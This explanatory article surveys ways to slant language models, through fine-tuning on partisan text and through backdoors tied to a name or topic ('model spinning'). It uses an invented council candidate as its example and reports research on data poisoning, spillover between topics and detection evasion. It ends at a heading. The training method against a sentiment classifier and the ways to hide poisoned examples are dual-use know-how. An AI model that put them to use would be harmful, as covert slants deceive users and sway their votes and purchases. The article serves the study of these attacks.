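# Slanting a language model's outputs with backdoor triggers or with biased training text

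## Two ways to slant a language model

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what comes next, one word or part of a word at a time. Chatbots, search assistants and news summarisers run on such models, and people ask them about products, employers and candidates for office. A *slant* is a consistent tilt in a model's outputs for or against a person, organisation, product or view. Its *target* is the person, organisation, product or topic it is about. A slant can arise by accident, because the text a model learned from leaned one way. Someone can also create one deliberately, either by training the model on text that mostly takes the desired side or by training it to tilt only when a chosen word, name or subject comes up.

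### How a model learns from text

The first and largest stage of training is *pretraining*, which uses a vast body of mostly web text. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training program then computes a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual next token. The penalty is about 4.6 for a probability of 1 in 100 and about 3.9 for 1 in 50. The program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the penalty slightly, then repeats this with more text. The procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true or fair. If most of the text about a company is admiring, admiring continuations become more probable.

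Developers rarely disclose their training data in full, but the Allen Institute for AI did so for one family of models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining text, 76 per cent of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supplied 0.04 per cent.

A newly pretrained model continues text fluently but follows instructions badly, so developers then use *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. *Instruction tuning* is fine-tuning on pairs of requests and answers, so that the model behaves as an assistant. The arithmetic is the same as in pretraining, except that the penalty counts only the tokens of the answer. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), this stage used about 2.1 million examples for Olmo 3, followed by 150,000 pairs of a preferred and a rejected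 answer. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the Olmo 3 family's training from instruction tuning onwards used 45 billion tokens in total, less than 1% of the pretraining total. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) points out that this small amount of data has a massive effect on behaviour. A slanted example in this data also competes with far less text than a slanted web page does in the pretraining data.

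The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that pretraining a leading model occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Partly because of this expense, most organisations that want their own model start from one that somebody else has trained.

Slanting a model is useful to a manipulator because many requests have more than one acceptable answer. Some acceptable summaries of an article or descriptions of a politician are warmer than others, and a model can favour the warm ones without stating anything false. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) use this in the attack they describe in *Spinning Language Models*. They note that the attack cannot work where only one output is correct, as when a program labels each word in a sentence as a noun or verb, because any change is clearly an error. The usual automatic score for a summary counts the words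 and phrases it shares with one that a person wrote, so a flattering summary can score nearly as well as a neutral one.

### A biased corpus and a backdoor

In an invented example, Ines Tarrow registered last week as a candidate for a city council, promising to get more housing built. The only text about her on the web is her registration and a two-line notice in a local paper. A supporter wants language models to describe her favourably.

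The supporter could assemble a *biased corpus*, a body of training text that mostly expresses one side's view, such as opinion pieces in favour of building, party leaflets, and speeches by politicians who agree with her. Fine-tuning on this text makes the model more likely to use its vocabulary and repeat its judgements when a request resembles it. The model would probably give warmer answers about housing construction and the party. Tarrow might benefit when a user mentions what she stands for, but almost nothing in the corpus connects her name to the praise. A user who asks about rent control, with no interest in Tarrow, may also get a changed answer. This effect on subjects other than the intended target is called *spillover*.

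A *backdoor* is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger. To build one, the supporter would need training examples that give favourable answers to requests mentioning Tarrow and ordinary answers to other requests. The ordinary examples train the model to leave its other behaviour unchanged, so anyone who tests it without typing "Tarrow" should see nothing odd. *Poisoning* means adding chosen examples to training data to change what the model learns. The *poisoning ratio* is the share of the training data that is poisoned, so 50 poisoned examples among 1,000 give a ratio of 5 per cent.

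Let P(y|x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to request x. Training on a biased corpus changes P(y|x) across a wide and loosely bounded range of requests, while a backdoor is meant to change it only for requests that contain the trigger. Experiments have to show how well either description holds in practice.

In 2021, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov introduced *model spinning*, a method of training a model to slant otherwise accurate outputs when a chosen name appears. They argued that a biased corpus depends on plenty of existing text, whereas a spun model can be made for a newcomer about whom nobody has written. Tarrow would be such a newcomer. She is also close to a *data void*, a subject with so little published about it that a few pages can dominate what people find.

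A backdoor's trigger can be a *trigger word*, a specific word or name that switches the behaviour on when it appears in the input, or a *topic trigger*, a subject that switches it on however the user phrases it. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) call these syntactic and semantic triggers. Their trigger words included "truck", "btw" and "honestly", and their topics were abortion, the company OpenAI and Joe Biden. A request about "the new pro-housing candidate" could set off a backdoor tied to Tarrow as a topic, but would not set off one tied to the word "Tarrow".

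Early backdoors in language software mostly relied on rare tokens unrelated to the behaviour they triggered. To get such a token into the input, an attacker usually has to control or alter the input. A name avoids this difficulty. Voters type "Tarrow" to learn about Tarrow, and reporters use the name in articles that other people will ask a model to summarise. For Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, propaganda is useful only if the slant appears for any article that mentions the name, including articles the attacker neither wrote nor altered. A name is also both trigger and target, which blurs the line between a trigger word and a topic trigger. Das and colleagues treat Joe Biden as a topic, for example, though his name is also a string of letters that could serve as a trigger word.

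### Who could do it, and what each controls

A model's builder controls everything about it, so they can poison any or all of the training data and don't have to hide this from coworkers who are in on the plan. Das and colleagues study this case because a company or activist might slant its own model for ideological reasons, with the users as victims. Whoever runs a chatbot can also slant its answers without any training by using a system prompt, a standing instruction that the user does not see.

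An attacker who offers a model for download has the same freedom, but only until release. The person who downloads the model may fine-tune it on clean data, and the slant has to survive that. Users of model-sharing sites know little about where a model came from, which helps the attacker. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov class both this method and dataset poisoning as supply-chain attacks.

A supplier of training data controls much less. Chaudhari and colleagues describe how organisations buy instruction-tuning examples from vendors, who employ contractors and crowdworkers, often thousands of them, working remotely with little supervision. A dishonest contractor can write some of the request-and-answer pairs but does not control the rest of the data, the training or the design of the model. However, the contractor can plausibly deny slanting an answer, because a mild slant can pass as a matter of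 style.

Someone who can only publish text that a crawler may collect is in the weakest position. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who can only post comments on other people's web pages. That attacker does not know which pages the crawler will fetch, and the developer's filters may discard the text before training. Tarrow's supporter is probably in this position, unless they work for an AI company or one of its vendors.

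### Measuring a slant

Warmth towards a target is harder to count than wrong answers, and researchers have settled on several substitutes.

A sentiment classifier is a small model that labels text as positive or negative. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used one trained on Yelp reviews and reported the share of outputs that it labelled as the attacker wished. This method is easy to run and repeat, but positive words raise the score whatever they describe, so a text can score as positive without improving anyone's reputation. For example, one of their spun models, continuing a news story about a lion, used the word "fantastic" three times in four sentences, once to describe "protection measures".

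A second language model can serve as judge and take the context into account. Das and colleagues had GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, grade the negativity of each answer from 0 to 10, then divided the result by 10. They expect that a more advanced grader would give different absolute scores but show the same trends. A more serious weakness is that model-based raters can miss subtle slants. They failed to catch those that Chaudhari and colleagues planted, such as disguised advertising, so a judge's finding of no slant is weak evidence of neutrality.

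Political questionnaires place a model on a left-right scale according to which statements it endorses. Refusals make this placement less reliable. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave the Political Compass Test to three versions of GPT-3.5. The neutral version declined to take a stance on 76 per cent of the items, the conservative version on 6 per cent and the liberal version on none. The neutral version's place in the centre was therefore based on about a quarter of the test. A general questionnaire would also miss a backdoor tied to Tarrow, since no item mentions her.

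Graf and colleagues measured preference between two named rivals, such as Boeing and Airbus. They took a passage that favours one company, made a copy with the names swapped, and checked which version the model assigned a higher probability, averaging over 20 pairs kept out of training. The two versions are otherwise identical, so positive wording cannot distort the result. But because the researchers supplied the passages, a model may assign a higher probability to praise of Boeing than to the same praise of Airbus and still never write either for a user.

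### Whether slanted answers move readers

Fisher and colleagues tested whether a slanted model changes people's minds, which none of these measures shows. They had 299 American Democrats and Republicans chat with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without knowing which. In one task, each participant played a mayor dividing money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare, discussed the division with the model, and then revised it. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education by 5.7 points on average and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. The three versions did not differ significantly in their persuasion techniques, but they framed the issues differently. The conservative version emphasized security and the liberal one equity, a kind of slant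 that requires no false statements.

About 54 per cent of the participants who used a slanted version recognised the bias, and their views shifted about as much as those of the participants who didn't. That comparison was not randomised. By contrast, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, randomly assigned participants to see a warning that the model leaned to one side, and found that the warning made the model less persuasive.

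People in such studies talk about politics because the task requires it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They built a chatbot, let registered voters from three US states get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the participant's own view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

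Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval that reaches zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points respectively. The covert effect was small partly because the chatbot raised the policy in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and never with four in ten of the covert group. Even among people who did receive an argument, a passing remark had little effect, an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. The covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

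Both teams created the slant through instructions rather than training, so their results concern how readers respond to slanted text, whatever its source. For a slant tied to a name, the most relevant result may be from a side test by Velez and colleagues, who paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented either a favourable or a balanced view of it. The favourable version shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. A voter who types "Tarrow" has likewise chosen the subject before the slant appears. But few users may ever type the name, since only about 0.7 per cent of conversations on the platform concerned the 2026 midterm elections.

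## Models fine-tuned on partisan text

Newspapers, party websites and political forums contain enough opinion to fill a biased corpus, and researchers have been fine-tuning language models on such text since at least 2021. The experiments from before 2025 used models that are now obsolete, so their exact figures are out of date. The experiments are still useful because they cover the whole range of training material, from newspaper archives to answers generated on request by another model.

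### Newspapers, forums and rewritten posts

*Truth, Lies, and Automation*, a 2021 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined whether language models could write disinformation. The researchers used GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models. One of their six tasks was "narrative elaboration", or turning a short prompt, such as a headline, into a medium-length story that fits a chosen worldview. GPT-3 did this well from the prompt alone, and fine-tuning made the results more consistent.

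Breaking Defense's *Researchers Warn Of ‘Dangerous’ Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale* quotes Andrew Lohn, one of the researchers, as saying that after half an hour of fine-tuning on a much smaller dataset than the original training had used, "GPT was now a New York Times writer". The team's machine-written news was convincing but contained careless mistakes, such as calling the president "Mayor Trump" in an article about a 2020 protest in Lafayette Park in Washington. After the researchers had checked the text for such mistakes, most of their colleagues struggled to tell whether a person or a program had written it.

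Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had this kind of fine-tuning in mind when they contrasted model spinning with training on a biased corpus. The method suits a newspaper with a large archive very well, but it does not suit Ines Tarrow, the invented council candidate.

A model can imitate a newspaper without adopting its politics. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) measured political lean directly, before and after training. They assembled six corpora of about equal size, with one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning corpus from news sites and another three from the discussion site Reddit. They used a classifier to remove posts that looked hateful, so that any shift would come from text without open abuse. They then trained two models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, further on each corpus. RoBERTa fills in missing words instead of writing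 long answers.

The researchers scored the models with the Political Compass Test, whose 62 statements yield a social score (liberal to conservative) and an economic score (left to right), each from −10 to 10. RoBERTa can't answer a questionnaire, so they gave it each statement followed by "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probability of filling the blank with words like "agree" and "endorse" to the probability of filling it with words like "disagree" and "refute".

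The models generally shifted in the political direction of the text they were trained on. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average, compared with 0.64 for news text. News text changed the economic score more, by 0.90 points compared with 0.61 for Reddit text. Feng and colleagues suggest that political arguments on social media are mostly about social issues, while newspapers report more on the economy. The largest single shift came from left-leaning Reddit text, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03.

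Most of the other shifts were small for a 20-point scale. Feng and colleagues also tried to produce a "hyperpartisan" RoBERTa by training it on more partisan text and repeating that text more often, but the scores stayed well short of the extremes. In that experiment, the slant did not grow in proportion to the size of the corpus.

The slant also affected tasks that don't call for an opinion. Feng and colleagues trained the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech. On hate speech against Black people, the version trained on right-leaning Reddit scored 88.0 and the version trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9. On hate speech against white people, the right-leaning version scored higher, at 86.9 compared with 86.2. These gaps are small, but a company using such a model for moderation would never see a political statement that might reveal the model's slant. Other researchers have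 since trained larger models in a similar way on other sources, including state media in *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*.

Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 24 chatbots 11 political orientation tests, ten times each. Most of the tests placed most of the chatbots left of centre, but the Nolan Test classified most of them as centrist. This difference between tests is a good reason to compare a fine-tuned model's scores with its scores before fine-tuning rather than with a supposed neutral zero.

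Rozado then fine-tuned models towards chosen political positions. The right-leaning one, RightWingGPT, was trained on 31,848 snippets of text totalling 6.8 million tokens, about a millionth of the amount of text in Olmo 3's pretraining. Some of the snippets were answers written by another language model.

Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024), in *PoliTune*, relied much more heavily on a second model to prepare the training text. They started with posts from Truth Social, a platform with a conservative audience, and from left-leaning Reddit forums. They warn that training on raw posts makes a model unreliable, because the arguments ramble and the styles clash. They therefore had Llama3-70B, a large Meta model, select suitable posts, invent a question that each post could answer, and write two polished answers from opposite sides. The original posts supplied little more than the subject and the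 political side. The training raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. For a question about finding credible sources, the preferred right-leaning answer recommended the Heritage Foundation and Fox News, and the rejected answer recommended the *New York Times* and the BBC.

### Spillover from immigration to guns

All these projects tried to give a model a general outlook, so they counted a change across many subjects as success. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, trained models on one subject at a time and measured how their outputs on the others changed.

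The researchers began with survey questions from the Pew Research Center, including 37 on immigration. GPT-4 expanded those 37 to 1,042 and wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each, in under 100 words and without naming the political side. The researchers did the same for crime and guns, the economy, gender, race and science, for a total of about 6,000 questions. Before training, they used GPT-3.5 to remove any question that also touched on one of the other topics. For example, the immigration set should not have included questions about crimes by immigrants. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B, a small Meta model, on about 1,000 answers from one side on one topic, and tested the resulting models on all six topics.

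GPT-4 labelled each test answer as left-leaning, neutral or right-leaning. The score for a topic is the right-leaning share minus the left-leaning share, so it runs from −1 to 1. On crime and guns, the original GPT-3.5 gave 32.9 per cent right-leaning and 43.9 per cent left-leaning answers, a score of −0.11. After fine-tuning on right-leaning answers about immigration, the model gave 76.2 per cent right-leaning and 12.4 per cent left-leaning answers on crime and guns, a score of 0.64.

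Llama-2-7B behaved differently. The table shows the percentage of right-leaning answers on each of the other topics, before and after the same immigration training.

| Topic of the test questions | GPT-3.5 before | GPT-3.5 after | Llama-2-7B before | Llama-2-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and guns | 32.9 | 76.2 | 46.1 | 26.9 |
| Economy | 9.1 | 75.1 | 16.9 | 32.9 |
| Gender | 2.4 | 50.5 | 9.5 | 30.4 |
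| Race | 3.4 | 60.4 | 6.5 | 24.2 |
| Science | 4.8 | 30.4 | 38.4 | 17.6 |

Training on right-leaning answers about immigration clearly worked on Llama-2-7B, since only 1.2 per cent of its immigration answers were still left-leaning. But the right-leaning share of its answers about guns fell, and the neutral share rose by about the same amount, from 2.1 to 21.0 per cent, while the left-leaning share stayed at about 52 per cent. Chen and colleagues use the shift from immigration to guns as their opening illustration, but it occurred in only one of their two models. Training on the economy did move Llama-2-7B's answers about guns to the right, to 67.7 per cent right-leaning, so the effect depends on the pairing of topics as well as the model. Training on left-leaning immigration answers had a more uniform effect, raising the left-leaning share on guns to 87.2 per cent in GPT-3.5 and 72.7 per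 cent in Llama-2-7B.

Much less text was sometimes enough. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on 100 left-leaning answers about gender brought its scores on the economy and race close to −1. A hundred right-leaning answers moved both scores well to the right but barely changed the score on immigration. Chen and colleagues also mixed 1,000 slanted answers about gender into Alpaca, a set of 52,000 ordinary instruction-tuning examples. The slanted answers made up about 2 per cent of the mixture and still shifted the model substantially on other topics. A dishonest contractor at a data vendor could plausibly write that share of a training set.

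These figures probably overstate what an ordinary user would notice. The test prompt required the model to reflect "a distinct political ideology" and state its position clearly, so the scores measure which side a model picks when it has to pick one. When answering many everyday questions, a model can hedge instead.

GPT-4 both wrote the training answers and graded the results, so a model could have scored higher by copying GPT-4's partisan phrasing. Chen and colleagues checked for this in two ways. Three people labeled answers themselves, and they agreed with GPT-4 well beyond chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.70 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers also had a different model, Claude 3 Sonnet, grade the fine-tuned models' answers to the Political Compass questions. After the right-leaning immigration training, the score had risen by 0.63 for GPT-3.5 and by 0.16 for Llama-2-7B.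 The spillover was therefore not only an artifact of GPT-4's grading, but it was weak in the smaller model.

### Newer models and milder text

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tried the same idea with much blander text on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. They wrote 200 questions about economics and had Claude Opus 4 answer them in dry academic prose, once from a free-market position and once from a left-leaning one. They told it not to mention parties or politicians. All the datasets passed OpenAI's automatic screening of fine-tuning data.

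A judge model then rated answers about ten other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, on a left-right scale from 0 to 1. The free-market version moved right by 0.186 on average, and the left-leaning version moved left by 0.168. Even answers about holidays and food shifted. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, hardly changed.

Fine-tuning can also slant a model unintentionally. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 50 workplace answers in the style of a personnel consultant. The answers explained individual complaints in terms of wider structures and emphasised the affected employee's perspective. The model moved left by 0.152 on unrelated subjects, about 90 per cent of the effect of the left-leaning economics set. A company could therefore introduce this slant while trying only to build a helpful personnel assistant.

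The researchers also put five of the training examples into the original model's system prompt, without any training. This reproduced most of the slant on economics. On other subjects, the prompt had much less effect than fine-tuning, and with the free-market examples it reproduced little of the shift. A chatbot operator who wants to slant only the answers on economics may therefore do better with a prompt than with a biased corpus.

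The size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the measure. Gemma-3 12B, a smaller Google model, moved only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. On a test built from public opinion surveys, GPT-4.1's partisan score fell from 0.05 to 0.01 after the free-market training and rose to 0.07 after the left-leaning training. Graham and colleagues did not test any reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

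Fine-tuning on one side's text may also make a model more likely to express extreme views of any kind. On 85 leading questions meant to draw out far-right views, the free-market version's extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28. On a matching set for far-left views, it rose from 0.11 to 0.31. A shift to the right alone would not produce the increase on the far-left questions. The added extremity is also a problem for a manipulator who wants the slant to go unnoticed.

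Narrow training does not always give a model a recognisable political leaning. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on fewer than 100 examples of a single question, "What's your favorite sports team?" One version learned to name teams from the American South and the other to name teams from coastal states. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal.

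Both versions changed their answers to nine political questions, but in similar ways and without a consistent direction. They expressed more support for both gun rights and abortion than the original model did. The original model almost always rated its support for gay marriage at 9 out of 9, while the fine-tuned versions occasionally answered 1. When Terry asked for reasons, some replies were nonsense and others contradicted the rating. The training may have taught the model to state opinions, which it had normally declined to do, or it may have damaged the model's coherence.

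Terry's experiment is the closest of these to promoting a named organisation, because its training text was little more than the names of sports teams. Training on that text changed answers on the unrelated topics of marriage and abortion.

### Why one topic moves another

A small invented model shows how spillover can arise. Suppose a language model's tendency to give a right-leaning answer on topic *t* is

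s(t) = g + u(t),

where g is a general political leaning and u(t) is specific to the topic. Right-leaning answers about immigration become more probable if training raises g or if it raises u(immigration). Nothing in the immigration data favours one over the other, so training raises both. The score on guns then rises by the increase in g, although no example mentioned guns. If g and u(immigration) are equally easy to change, half of the shift on immigration spills over to every other topic.

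In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found something like these two components. They fine-tuned left-leaning and right-leaning versions of four small models, including Llama 3.1 8B, on each topic in Chen and colleagues' dataset. They then compared the activity of individual neurons (the small computing units inside a model) between the two versions. About 4.35 per cent of neurons differed strongly on all six topics, and the researchers called these general political neurons. Another 0.65 per cent were more topic-specific.

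To test whether the neurons caused the slant, the researchers copied the activity of the general neurons from a right-leaning version into the original model as it generated text. Its answers moved right across topics. When they copied the activity of topic-specific neurons instead, answers on the corresponding topic shifted a lot and answers on other topics only a little. They then repeated the fine-tuning with the general neurons frozen, and spillover between topics fell by 20 per cent on average. It should have fallen much further if those neurons fully explained the spillover, so either they carry only part of the general leaning or training can produce it in another way.

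*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) describes the shared component as a direction. At each of its 32 layers, Llama 3.1 8B represents text as a list of 4,096 numbers. Tam fed the model 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress and trained a simple classifier to predict each author's party from those numbers. At layer 18, a single weighted sum of the numbers was higher for a random Republican tweet than for a random Democratic one about 94.5 per cent of the time.

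Tam then pushed the model's internal state along this direction as it generated text. Pushing one way made the model continue "Medicare for All would" with praise for comprehensive insurance, while pushing the other way produced "a nightmare for taxpayers". If fine-tuning on immigration shifts the internal state along the same direction, it should also change the model's answers about guns.

That last step is still a guess. Tam pushed the model's internal state while it was writing, without changing its weights, so the results don't show which way fine-tuning moves that state. The direction may partly reflect how politicians of each party write rather than what they believe. The direction also doesn't capture everything partisan in the model. After Tam removed it, some answers were bland but others still leaned left or right, and Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy several dimensions.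 The pushes also didn't always work as intended. A push to the right made the model describe enlarging the Supreme Court as "a power grab by Trump" and then argue that a larger court would be constitutional. A more direct test would be to fine-tune a model on immigration, measure how far its state moves along the direction when it answers questions about guns, and check whether cancelling that movement removes the spillover.

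Graham and colleagues found a stranger sign of a shared component when they asked their economics models to choose between physical directions, such as turning left or right at a fork. The original GPT-4.1 chose the "right" option (right, clockwise, starboard or east) 47 per cent of the time, the free-market version 54 per cent and the left-leaning version 42 per cent. The training text contained no partisan labels, so the models must have linked the economic arguments to the words "left" and "right" on their own. The choice between east and west did not change, which suggests a shallow association between words.

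In the invented model, including ordinary answers about guns in the training data limits spillover, because raising g would then make those answers less probable. Graham and colleagues tried a cruder form of this by adding an equal amount of general assistant data to the economics sets. The free-market model then still shifted significantly on only 2 of the 10 other subjects, while the left-leaning model still shifted significantly on all 10, by about half as much as before.

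### Which targets a biased corpus suits

A biased corpus is useful to a party, a think tank or a campaigning newspaper. Such a group wants to spread an outlook, so it benefits if training on immigration also shifts a model's answers about the economy. It also no longer needs a large archive. Chen and colleagues expanded 37 immigration questions into a thousand, and Graham and colleagues needed only 200 model-written answers. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's objection that a biased corpus depends on existing text is therefore weaker than it was in 2021. It still has some force, because Claude Opus 4 could write free-market answers only because its training text contained plenty of free-market argument.

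Such training can help or hurt a famous person indirectly. When Tam's model continued the words "Bernie Sanders represents", a push to the left produced "a champion of the working class" and a push to the right produced "the radical left". The model already associated Sanders with one side, so changing its general leaning changed how it described him. It has no such association for Tarrow. If pro-housing text did make a model describe her more favorably, it would do the same for a rival who had also promised to get more homes built.

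Kristina Lerman, one of Chen's co-authors, told Blumenthal in *How easy is it to get AIs to talk like a partisan?* that firms might manipulate language models to favour their own products over their competitors'. Firms would have the same difficulty, because text that argues for lighter regulation of aircraft makers would help Airbus as much as Boeing. To favour one over the other, the training examples have to name the companies, whether people or another model writes the examples.

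A biased corpus is also hard to hide. Terry needed only nine questions to see that training on sports teams had changed a model's politics. Anyone who compared Tarrow's pro-housing model with the original on rent control or taxes might notice the difference, even if they had never heard of her.

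## Model spinning, which ties a slant to a name

To favour Airbus over Boeing, a manipulator needs a model that responds to a company's name. Researchers had built backdoors of this kind before 2021, but most forced one fixed output. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) describes a next-word predictor, like those on phone keyboards, that ends a particular sentence with a word the attacker chose. *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning* (2020) ties the phrase "help refugees" to one malicious translation. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Putting words into the system's mouth*, planted mistranslations with poisoned text that made up only 0.02 per cent of a translation system's training set.

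The trigger can also be a person's name. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020), a classifier of film reviews gives a positive label to 98 per cent of reviews that mention the director Ed Wood, while its accuracy on the ordinary test reviews stays at 91 per cent. One reviewer complained that even Ed Wood could have made a better film, and the classifier labelled that review positive, though anyone who reads it can see that the label is wrong.

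A fixed sentence is just as conspicuous in the output of a model that generates text. Some researchers still use one for convenience, as in the "sentiment steering" data behind *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), where every poisoned answer contains the words "You are stupid!" *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit* (2020) came closer to a real slant with a model that wrote toxic text after a trigger sentence, in no prescribed wording. In every setting, more than 73 per cent of its responses to the trigger were toxic. However, the attacker had to insert the trigger sentence into the prompt, and the task was open-ended completion, so the model had no source article to represent accurately.

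### Sentiment tied to a product name

In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) tied sentiment to phrases that ordinary people type. They added 50 negative sentences about "James Bond: No Time to Die", labeled "positive", to a sentiment classifier's 67,439 training examples. The classifier then labeled all 100 negative test sentences about the film "positive". Its accuracy on other text fell by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

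They also made poisoned examples that never mention the film, so that a developer could not find them by searching for its title. Fifty of these still flipped 49 per cent of the test sentences. A developer could look for text that isn't fluent English, as many of the poisoned examples weren't, but neither were many genuine ones. When the researchers used a language model to rank the training data by how improbable each sentence was, the top 622 examples contained only 18 of the 50 poisoned ones. Comparing each example with the misclassified test sentences worked better, finding 42 after 1,555 examples, but that method only helps a developer who already knows the trigger phrase.

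In their second experiment, they fine-tuned a text-generating model on about 50,000 Reddit comments mixed with hostile statements about the Apple iPhone, then read 100 continuations of the words "Apple iPhone". Negative continuations appeared only with at least 50 poisoned examples that named the phone. With 150 examples that did not name it, nearly 20 per cent of the continuations were negative, one of the milder ones being "is just not a very great device."

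Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov group the work by Wallace and colleagues with attacks that output a fixed text or label regardless of context. That describes the film classifier but not the iPhone model, which produced varied complaints. A more important difference from model spinning is that Wallace and colleagues got their slant from 100 hostile statements they wrote themselves. Their model's task was also much easier than summarization, which requires output that is faithful to the article.

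### The argument from missing text

In *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors*, the first version of their paper, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) asked what an attacker would need to slant a summarizer towards a politician. Because a summarizer learns from articles paired with their summaries, the attacker would need many varied articles that mention the politician, each with a summary that is both accurate and favourable.

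For an emerging politician or a new product, no such text exists. The attacker could write the summaries by hand, but that would take a lot of work. A program could write them only if it could already summarise any article about the politician favourably, and that program is what the attacker is trying to build. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore called the problem "circular".

The first step of this argument is sound, because no one could find a thousand favourable articles about Ines Tarrow, the invented council candidate.

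The claim about writing examples by hand is weaker. Wallace and colleagues got a measurable effect from about a hundred handwritten statements, and a volunteer could write a hundred sentences in praise of Tarrow in a day. Those sentences would probably teach a model to continue her name with praise. They would help much less in teaching a model to write an accurate but warm summary of a report on a planning dispute, so the argument is stronger for summarizers than for models that continue a text.

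The circularity came from the limits of the tools available in 2021, and it disappeared once an attacker could ask another model for slanted text. *Propaganda AI* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025), for example, used GPT-4o-mini to write 100 negative answers about a public figure.

In 2021, positive text was hard to generate on demand but easy to recognise automatically, using a sentiment classifier that anyone could download for free. Model spinning uses such a classifier in place of the favourable example summaries that the attacker lacks. The attacker adjusts the model until the classifier rates its output as positive.

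### Training a summarizer against a sentiment classifier

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov worked mainly with BART, a summarizer with 140 million parameters (the weights that training adjusts). Their main dataset was XSum, which pairs BBC news articles with short summaries. It has 204,045 articles for training and 11,332 for testing.

The first step is to put the trigger into the training articles. For each article and its summary, a program finds a name that occurs in both and replaces it everywhere with the trigger. If the trigger is "Tarrow", a report that a footballer called Smith has joined a new club becomes a report that Tarrow has joined it, and the summary changes to match. The altered summary is as neutral as the original. The altered article is false, but it still works for training because the model has to learn to write favourably whenever the name appears, whatever the subject, and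 a large news archive covers many subjects. The attacker therefore needs no existing text about Tarrow.

A cruder method replaces a random word in the article with the trigger and leaves the summary unchanged. The model then learns never to mention the trigger in its summaries, presumably because none of the training summaries contained it. A favourable summary that omits the candidate's name would be of little use to a campaign. This method also produced a weaker slant, with 60.5 per cent positive summaries compared with 65.3 per cent for the name swap.

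The second step is to connect the classifier. At each position in the summary, BART assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but a sentiment classifier takes actual words as input. Converting the probabilities to words by picking the most probable one at each position would block training. A small change in the probabilities usually leaves the same word most probable, so the classifier's score would stay the same and the training program could not determine which way to adjust the model.

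Instead, the researchers gave the classifier a blend of all the possible words, which they call a *pseudo-word*. The classifier represents each token *i* internally as a list of numbers, its embedding eᵢ. If BART assigns token *i* the probability pᵢ, the pseudo-word at that position is

p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + p₃e₃ + …

with one term for every token in the vocabulary.

Suppose BART is filling the gap in "A … lion has escaped" and gives "young" a probability of 0.7, "dangerous" 0.2 and "magnificent" 0.1. The classifier receives the average of the three words' embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. Moving a little probability from "dangerous" to "magnificent" changes this average slightly and raises the positive score slightly. The training program can calculate the effect of every such change and trace it back through the classifier to BART's weights. All three words fit a lion, so the summary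 can become more positive while staying on its subject.

The classifier's weights stay frozen during training. Otherwise, training might reduce the penalty by making the classifier label everything positive.

### The four-part loss

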